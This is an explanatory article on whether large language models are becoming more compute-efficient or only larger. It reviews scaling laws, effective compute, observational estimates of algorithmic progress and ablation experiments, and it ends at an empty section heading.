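# Are large language models getting more efficient at intelligence, or only bigger?

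## What is measured when intelligence gets cheaper to compute

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. People use it to answer questions, write code or carry out longer tasks. These models improve every year. Researchers may have found methods that get more learning out of each unit of computation, or developers may simply have bought more computation and used more text. When a model from 2026 beats one from 2020 on a test, the score alone does not show which explains the improvement.

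Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps records on AI development, estimates that the computation used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 1,600 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-3 did in 2020. But training has also become more efficient. In a newsletter, Epoch AI points to gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, which took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. Newer models don't always take more computation to train, either. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. The dispute is therefore over how much of the progress comes from more computation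 and how much from greater efficiency, and the answer depends heavily on what one measures.

### Tokens, parameters and operations

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned; GPT-3 has about 175 billion. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token throughout the training text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The usual measure of error is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

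Later training stages prepare the pretrained model for use. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts problems in mathematics or code, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change its parameters.

All of this consumes floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For pretraining there is a simple estimate:

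training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens for GPT-3, and multiplying these by 6 yields 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. This total leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, because attention typically uses less than a tenth of the compute.

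Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the parameters, so the rule uses their active parameters rather than the total. Trinity Large, one of the open models for which *ÜberWeb* (2026) calculates training compute, has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total would have inflated the answer thirtyfold. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count because the model must first write the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the compute at 8 FLOP per parameter for each token the model writes in its attempts, or 10 if a reference model also scores the text.

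### Four kinds of efficiency

"Efficiency" may refer to how much training compute, running compute, data or energy a model uses per unit of ability. Writers often switch between these measures, even though one can improve while another gets worse.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b matched GPT-3's training compute and is more capable, but it needed far more text. It is a mixture of experts that, according to OpenAI, has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active. With so few active parameters, the rule above implies that it trained on something like 15 trillion tokens, about fifty times as many as GPT-3. It also takes less compute to run. At two operations per active parameter, gpt-oss-20b uses about 7 billion FLOP per token, compared with 350 billion for GPT-3, though a model that reasons at length before answering uses up part of the saving on extra tokens.

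The compute needed to run a model can also fall because its developer deliberately uses extra compute to train it. A small model trained on far more text than is efficient for its size takes more compute to train than a larger model of equal quality, but less each time someone uses it. Meta's smaller Llama models are examples.

Data efficiency can also improve by using more compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and put no limit on compute. Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped only up to a point, after which the models overfitted, learning quirks of the training text that did not carry over to new text. They got better results by penalizing large parameter values much more strongly and averaging the predictions of many separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would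 need 5.17 times as much text to do as well, even with unlimited compute. They did this work because they expect a shortage of text, as web text grows about 3 percent a year while compute for pretraining grows fourfold.

Energy efficiency depends on both the models and the chips that run them. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested models small enough to run on personal computers and measured how many questions they answered correctly per watt of power. This figure rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Correct answers per joule, which counts the energy used over a whole answer, rose 18-fold. Better models again contributed a factor of 3.1, but better chips contributed 5.9 because newer chips also finish sooner.

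### The scaling law

Pretraining is unusually predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a single formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the additional error from having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the additional error from training on a finite amount of text.

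Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and re-estimated the constants from data they read off a published chart: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, had too little training data for its size. Its limited size adds 0.05 to the predicted loss, and its limited training data adds 0.13. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the text. For Chinchilla, the two terms are about 0.08 each, and the predicted loss drops from 2.00 to 1.97. Despite this small difference in predicted loss, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, by more than 7 points on MMLU.

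Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is the best one only for getting the lowest loss out of a fixed training budget. Meta gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. On the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model of about 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss for less than a fifth of the training compute, but every later use of it would have cost four times as much. (Meta used different text, so the numbers illustrate the trade and do not measure it.)

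The same constants also imply that scale alone reduces error slowly. With the best split between model size and training text, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the error above E.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

If an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs 2.5 × 10^23, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because the old one needs four times the compute for the same result. A run that uses 10^24 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, meaning it should produce as good a model as the old method would with four times the compute. Effective compute is always relative to a particular older method.

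Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one by the old method and one with the improvement added. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the improved model's performance. The gain is C′/C.

This procedure starts from equal compute, while the worked case above starts from an equal score. The two agree if the gain is the same at every scale. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that the extra compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results may differ from the compute 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 results, though people often treat the two as one number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain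 as a function of compute. When they compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, they measured a gain of 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one.

Epoch AI uses the term "software progress" for the fall over time in the training compute that a given ability requires. Many sources call this "algorithmic progress", but it may come from better data just as well as from better algorithms. Nobody observes it directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers usually treat capability as the product of training compute and a second factor, and attribute to that factor any growth that compute does not explain. Economists infer productivity in much the same way, from output that capital and labor do not explain. If the gains from software depend on scale, that formula is wrong, and some of the benefit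 of spending more on compute is wrongly attributed to better methods. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute reduces varied advances to one dimension, but uses it as a practical simplification.

Distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the accounting of training compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities while using 3 percent of its training compute. Such figures normally omit the compute used to train the larger model, without which the smaller one could not have learned so efficiently. Distillation of this sort reduces the compute needed to reproduce an ability that a larger model already has, but it does not let a developer with the same compute budget reach a higher level of ability.

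### What counts as the same ability

Every one of these measures compares models of equal ability, and there is no agreed scale for that.

Prediction error is the cleanest thing to measure, because it varies smoothly and follows the scaling law, but it is remote from what people want from a model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that carefully chosen or expert-written training data probably raises scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, without a similar improvement in prediction error on ordinary text. A study of prediction error could therefore miss an improvement that a study of benchmarks would detect.

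Measured efficiency gains vary widely between benchmarks. InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions from human examples and ratings. Davidson and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain at more than 3,900 on instruction following, more than 130 on some other language tests, and nothing on many. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reports that in image recognition, the time it takes for the required compute to halve can also vary by a factor of ten depending on the performance level chosen. Developers can also train models towards the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is elsewhere.

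Combining many benchmarks into one index reduces these problems, but the result still depends on which index is used. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, finds a 90 percent acceleration in 2024 on Epoch AI's own capabilities index. The acceleration that year was 40 percent on the time horizon used by METR, an evaluation group that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first overall and first in mathematics, but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

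Usefulness at work changes differently from the other measures, because an employer needs a system that succeeds nearly every time. An example on Willison's blog (2024) is a food delivery app that works 80 percent of the time, which is too unreliable to be useful. A small gain in reliability may be worth more to a business when a system is already close to perfect than a large gain at a lower level, so a measure of work done could stay flat while benchmark scores climb, then jump when they barely change.

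### Brute force and the bitter lesson

The suspicion that models are only getting bigger owes much to a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use ever more computation eventually work best, by a large margin. In chess, his main example, many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the system that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Those researchers dismissed it as "brute force". Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and attributed it to the steadily falling price of computation.

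Sutton's essay praises search and learning because these methods keep improving as computation grows, though readers often take it as a case for size alone. He has hesitated to count language models as an example. In a 2025 interview quoted by Rogers (2026), he said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Rogers argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that language models work because of the scale of human data and not computation alone.

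Researchers give three main answers to the question of whether models are becoming more efficient or only bigger.

One view is that efficiency is rising fast, with the training compute needed for a given ability falling several-fold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end of these estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies such gains by the growth in spending and estimates that effective pretraining compute is rising more than tenfold a year.

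Another view is that most of the apparent rise in efficiency comes from scale and data. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the historical gain they could explain to two changes that help mainly in large training runs. The researcher Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI summarizes, credits better training data.

The remaining answer is that a far more efficient way of learning exists, as the human brain suggests, and that language models will not lead to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* anticipates a different kind of AI needing very little compute to reach general intelligence. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

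## Estimates from the record of past models

Most published language models have a release date and a test score, and researchers know or can estimate the training compute for many of them. These three facts are enough to estimate the speed of software progress without training new models. Some researchers fit a formula that relates performance to compute, data and date across many models. Others pick a fixed score and measure how fast the least training compute any model has used to reach it falls over time.

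Researchers had earlier used both approaches in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

### A scaling law with a date in it

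Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published the founding study for language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard test sets, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. For 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, they had all the data the analysis required, namely prediction error, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text.

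They began with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which error falls as parameters (N) and training tokens (D) increase. They then let each parameter and each token become worth more as the years pass, replacing N and D with "effective" quantities:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. If g_D were 0.69, for example, one token would be as useful for training as two tokens were a year earlier. A computer searches for the constants and growth rates that best fit the recorded errors. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of g_N + g_D. The compute needed to reach a given error therefore halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

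The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well the others predicted it. The version they preferred explained about 91 percent of the variation in the left-out results. It gave a halving time for required compute of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction of about 2.7-fold per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Later writers usually round the yearly figure to 3. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with updated data, which left the central estimate unchanged but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

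Compounded from 2014 to 2023, this rate implies that better methods were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation because they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They could hardly have observed one, because nobody in 2014 trained a model with anything close to the compute used in 2023.

Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which accounts for roughly 20 of the approximately 34 doublings in effective compute. The researchers also divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. By this method, scale produced 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in prediction and algorithms 5 to 40 percent. The share for algorithms was 41 percent between a simple recurrent network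 of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, but only 7 percent between an early Transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. The researchers think it more likely that spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved than that innovation slowed. When they let the rate of algorithmic progress change partway through the period, the estimated rate was slightly higher in the later years.

### The cheapest model to reach a score

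The 2024 study covers only pretraining and stops before developers began training models to reason at length. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an estimate for 2023 to 2025 that includes some of the gains from later training. He matched Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. At five-point intervals on the index, he listed each model that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in the compute required.

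The median slope was 16-fold a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted average of nearly 60-fold, giving no weight to the highest scores because few models had reached them. Taking other studies into account, he estimated 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Scher also checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. The newer model had the advantage of reasoning before it answered, unlike the older one. But Scher found that the two were also close in ability after pretraining alone.

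Scher measured what he calls "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed for an ability falls after someone first achieves it. Unlike the leader, developers who are catching up know that the goal is reachable, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to match last year's best model is therefore compatible with much slower gains for a company trying to build a better model with the same compute.

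The individual slopes also vary, from 2-fold a year to 30,000-fold. The steepest, at a score of 45, is based on six models released within less than seven months. The first is xAI's Grok 3, which took an unusually large amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute, but not because anyone had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. Epoch AI mentions a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar scores and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

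Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Scher's result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the calculation without those two models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah conceded the point but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers tune newer models more heavily to benchmarks and because reasoning models replace some training compute with compute used when they run.

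Scher's original post forecast the least compute that would produce a score of 65 by September 2026, and Shah replied with his own forecast. The record a year earlier was 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall, to 1.9 × 10^23, and Shah a 13-fold fall, to 3 × 10^23. They expected similar trends and disagreed mainly about how much of the fall counted as algorithmic progress.

The choice between the two methods can matter more than the choice of models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied both to the same 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Using a statistical model, they found that efficiency gains common to all developers were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute over about twenty months, or a little over threefold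 a year. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

These results are compatible. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of the range, even within a single company. When models vary that much, the least training compute needed to reach a given score will tend to fall as more models appear, even if the typical model does not improve. That minimum is the right measure for estimating how soon a small developer could reproduce an ability, but its decline is biased upward as a measure of how fast the field is learning to train models.

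### When better methods and bigger budgets go together

The statistical method has a different weakness, because the formula in the 2024 study assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is untrue, and that developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

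If the companies with the best methods also train on the most text, their models do well for both reasons. The formula includes only the amount of text, so the fit exaggerates how much extra text helps. Each year's improvement then looks equivalent to only a small increase in text, and the estimate of progress is too low. If the companies with better methods use less text, perhaps because they can lead the market without it, the estimate is too high.

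Whitfill ran simulations using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, with true progress in data efficiency set at 45 percent a year. The standard analysis gave an estimate of 16.5 percent when better methods coincided with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93 percent when they coincided with less (a correlation of −0.5).

Whitfill thinks the direction of the bias is hard to know, but one comparison suggests that the 2024 study's published rate of progress is too high. In experiments that held the training method fixed, the exponent describing how error falls with more text was about 0.37, while the study estimated it at about 0.04. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to this exponent, so the study may have overstated the rate by a factor of nine. If that correction applied to the whole rate, the yearly gain would drop from 2.7-fold to about 12 percent. Whitfill calls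 this a first-pass figure and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

In later work that bears on his argument, Mertens and colleagues estimated a separate level of efficiency for each major developer and found large differences. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, a pattern that would make estimates of progress too high, but the tendency was not statistically significant.

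The researchers' estimate of a little over threefold a year allows for lasting differences between companies, so it offers some support for the original rate. But that support is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the gain appears between the first and second thirds of the period, with none in the last. When the researchers kept only the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain shrank to about 2.2-fold over the twenty months and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They also left out reasoning models because they lacked data on how much compute those models use to reason.

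Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took another way around the problem. They first placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using 38 benchmarks that overlap enough to link old models with new ones. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as follows:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families. Models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in method could not distort the result. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

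This design addresses much of Whitfill's objection, but it makes k depend on just twelve models. The estimated yearly gain is 4-fold with the Llama 2 family and 20-fold with the Llama 3.1 family, and statistical error widens the range to 1-fold to 50-fold. As a check, the researchers also tried the cheapest-model method, which gave a median of about 10-fold and a range of 2-fold to 400-fold. They considered this method less reliable.

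Both studies' central estimates are well above 12 percent a year, so the ninefold correction looks too severe. However, neither study has enough data to rule out slow progress.

### Amodei's guess and the role of hardware

People inside AI companies have far better records than outside researchers, but publish little from them. One exception is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He describes a steady flow of "compute multipliers", improvements that let a company reach the same result with less compute. Most are small, around 1.2-fold, some are about 2-fold, and occasionally one is about 10-fold. In 2020, his team estimated that such improvements amounted to 1.68-fold a year. He guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4-fold a year.

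Amodei adds that companies put all of these savings into training smarter models because a better model is worth so much to them. On his account, efficiency makes developers more willing to pay for scale.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes disputes Amodei's estimate of a 4-fold gain a year from software. Amodei had worked on Transformer-based language models for about seven years, and at that rate the total gain over the period would be about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe. He suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains as software gains, and gives two hypothetical examples.

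Multiplying Amodei's rate by the growth in compute would count some gains twice. For example, a company might use its chips at 60 percent of their theoretical speed, then buy more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and drop to 40 percent. If its engineers get back to 60 percent, they might call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider would see only that the company has more compute and uses it as well as before. Another company might buy new chips that can calculate with less precise numbers, and its engineers might adapt the training method to use them. If training becomes 1.3 times cheaper as a result, the same saving could be credited to both the software and the chips.

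Some readers replied that Amodei meant 4-fold as the current rate and would have given a lower one for earlier years. Byrnes answered that the remark still implies a total of at least 3,000-fold, which he considers just as implausible. He also admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows more about training them than almost anyone.

Amodei's own account supports part of the charge, because it suggests that his 4-fold rate includes hardware gains. He writes that new generations of hardware have the same effect as better algorithms, and that the older figure of 1.68 left hardware out. He also uses the 4-fold rate to predict how much cheaper a new model should be to train. If the rate does describe cost, the hardware gains have to be removed before it can be compared with the other estimates. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI figure that the computation a dollar buys rises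 about 30 percent a year. Dividing the 4-fold rate by that increase leaves software progress of about 3-fold a year.

### Epoch AI's review and the case for fast progress

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given ability falls about 10-fold a year when the later stages of training are included. He put an 80 percent chance on the true figure being between 2-fold and 50-fold, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Epoch AI had published no newer estimate of the rate by November 2026. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on AI governance, still gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold.

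Much of the uncertainty comes from missing information about compute. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning and other later training, so analysts usually count pretraining alone. Scher thinks this makes little difference for most of the models in his data, because he believes their later training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. He names Grok 4 as an exception. As developers put more compute into these later stages, leaving it out will understate what new models required and make progress look faster than it was.

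Even for pretraining, compute figures for leading commercial models may be guesses. Mertens and colleagues calculate that scale alone can account for the entire improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, because training compute rose about 5,000-fold between them. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is roughly eight times that of the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. They took their figures for such models from a website that publishes its own estimates. When they repeated the analysis without those figures, scale was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

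Tuning models to benchmarks also biases the estimates upward. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more skepticism about fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks, but he admits that he cannot quantify the bias.

His main defense of a fast rate is that different methods all point to several-fold gains a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates aren't independent. For instance, Scher and *Rosetta Stone* both use data collected by Epoch AI, and nearly all the estimates use benchmark scores that developers try to raise.

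Ho also compares gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which requires little statistical modeling. The comparison uses the MMLU scores of OpenAI's other models that do not reason before answering to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result is an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Whitfill's objection is much weaker here because both models come from the same company and used similar amounts of compute.

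Still, this is only one pair of models, and over five years, a 2-fold annual gain compounds to about 30-fold and a 5-fold gain to about 3,000-fold. The newer model also has the advantage of reasoning before it answers, which uses extra compute that users pay for and that the training figure doesn't include. The comparison is good evidence that training has become more efficient, but it supports the lower half of Ho's range more than his central guess of 10-fold.

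### A rate without causes

Ho finds his best guess, a 10-fold gain in efficiency each year, hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs are not very different.

Records of past models offer little help with this question because they include only the compute used and the resulting score. The 2024 study could not distinguish better ways of learning from text and better text. Under its preferred formula, most of the gain came from using data more efficiently and little from using parameters more efficiently. But Ho reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result, while the estimated overall rate of improvement was much more stable.

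The researchers also could not determine whether the gains came from many inventions or a few. Their preferred formula assumes that progress multiplies the value of compute equally at every scale. They also tried versions in which the exponents of the scaling law change over time, so that newer methods help large models more than small ones, and these predicted the data almost as well. The 231 results could therefore reflect either a steady supply of new ideas or a few old ones that help more as developers use more compute.

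## Experiments that test one improvement at a time

Experiments can separate causes that are hard to separate in the record of past models. If two models differ in only one component, any difference in the compute they need comes from that component. The most thorough experiment of this kind appears in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study of past models implies. They published the paper in November 2025 and have since revised it for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

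### Swapping single components

The researchers started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Training it takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly a 200-millionth of the compute used for GPT-3. They replaced one component with an older alternative, retuned the learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the parameters) and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every version could reach. This is a low standard, since a model at that level typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 200.

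| Component | What it does | Change tested | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Turns the input of each artificial neuron into its output | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Place of normalization | Rescales the numbers passing through the network | After each operation to before it | 1.87 |
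| Type of normalization | As above | Layernorm to the simpler RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the step size during training | Three common schedules | Under 1.05 |
| Optimizer | Computes each adjustment to the parameters | Plain gradient descent (SGD) to AdamW | 1.67 |

None of these changes doubled the model's efficiency. The researchers also noticed that papers proposing a new method usually report larger gains than later comparisons do. Even the later comparisons vary, with other groups reporting gains from 1.1-fold to 1.7-fold for rotary position encoding.

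Researchers usually assume that separate gains multiply, so that a 2-fold and a 3-fold improvement together make a 6-fold one. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer, similar to the original 2017 design, by changing four components back at once. Multiplying the separately measured gains gave a predicted 3.55-fold difference between the Retro and modern versions, but the actual difference was 1.33-fold. When they compared the modern Transformer with the older LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold, but they measured only 7.9-fold.

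Their explanation is that components suit one another. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping the engine alone exaggerates how much engines have improved. The size of the overlap is uncertain, however. The gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted across models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7 and 5.9. The LSTM comparison then still falls far short of its prediction, but the Retro Transformer comparison no longer does.

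For three kinds of improvement they did not test, the researchers took rough figures from earlier work: 2-fold for mixture of experts, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying 7.9 by all three gives a total of about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small to account for the estimate of 22,000.

### A gap that widens with compute

Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps what it retains in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer uses attention to draw directly on every earlier token in the passage. The 7.9-fold gain applies at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. At the lowest loss the researchers compared, the gain was 29-fold.

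The reason is that error falls faster with compute in one network than in the other. Suppose the error is K × C^−a for the old method and M × C^−b for the new one, where C is training compute, K and M are constants, and b is larger than a. Let G be the compute-equivalent gain, so that the new method needs only C/G to match the old method at C:

K × C^−a = M × (C/G)^−b

Solving for G gives

G = (K/M)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

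If a and b are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. On a chart of error against compute with logarithmic axes, the new method then shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. If b is larger than a, the gain grows without limit as compute increases.

Gundlach and colleagues found scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows with compute as C^0.28, so it increases about 90-fold between 10^16 and 10^23 FLOP without any new invention. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the gain grows 57 percent a year (5^0.28 ≈ 1.57).

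The answer also depends on which method's compute C measures. In the formula above, C is the old method's compute. If C is the new method's compute, the gain grows as C^(b/a − 1), or C^0.39, and increases about 520-fold over the same range. The smaller figure applies when asking how much compute a Transformer would have saved in matching an LSTM, and the larger one applies when asking how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer.

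The changes made to the Transformer since 2017 had no comparable effect. As compute grew, the Retro and modern versions improved at almost the same rate, and changing the optimizer made little difference to that rate. Within the range of these experiments, the later refinements helped by about the same factor at every level of compute, while the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with compute.

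### Correcting the balance between size and text

The study identifies one other improvement that grows with scale, the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Under the earlier rule of Kaplan and colleagues, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this with the Chinchilla rule, finding that both should grow roughly as C^0.5. They traced part of the error to learning-rate schedules that the earlier study had not matched to the length of each run.

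According to the scaling law, the mistake wastes a larger share of compute as budgets grow. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the error due to limited text falls as D^−0.37, where D is the amount of text. If text grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, this error falls as C^−0.10 and eventually makes up most of the error above the unavoidable minimum. With the best split between model size and text, all the error above that minimum falls as C^−0.18.

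Under the same constants, a model with about 41 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens would have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with about 60 percent of the compute, a 1.6-fold gain. A better balance between parameters and training tokens would have given the larger Gopher a 2-fold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain at a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use to represent 2023. They calculated this figure without new training runs. As Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains, they assumed the Chinchilla rule was correct and projected how much compute the older rule would have required. Developers who had never followed the older rule exactly had less to gain.

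### How the total depends on the baseline

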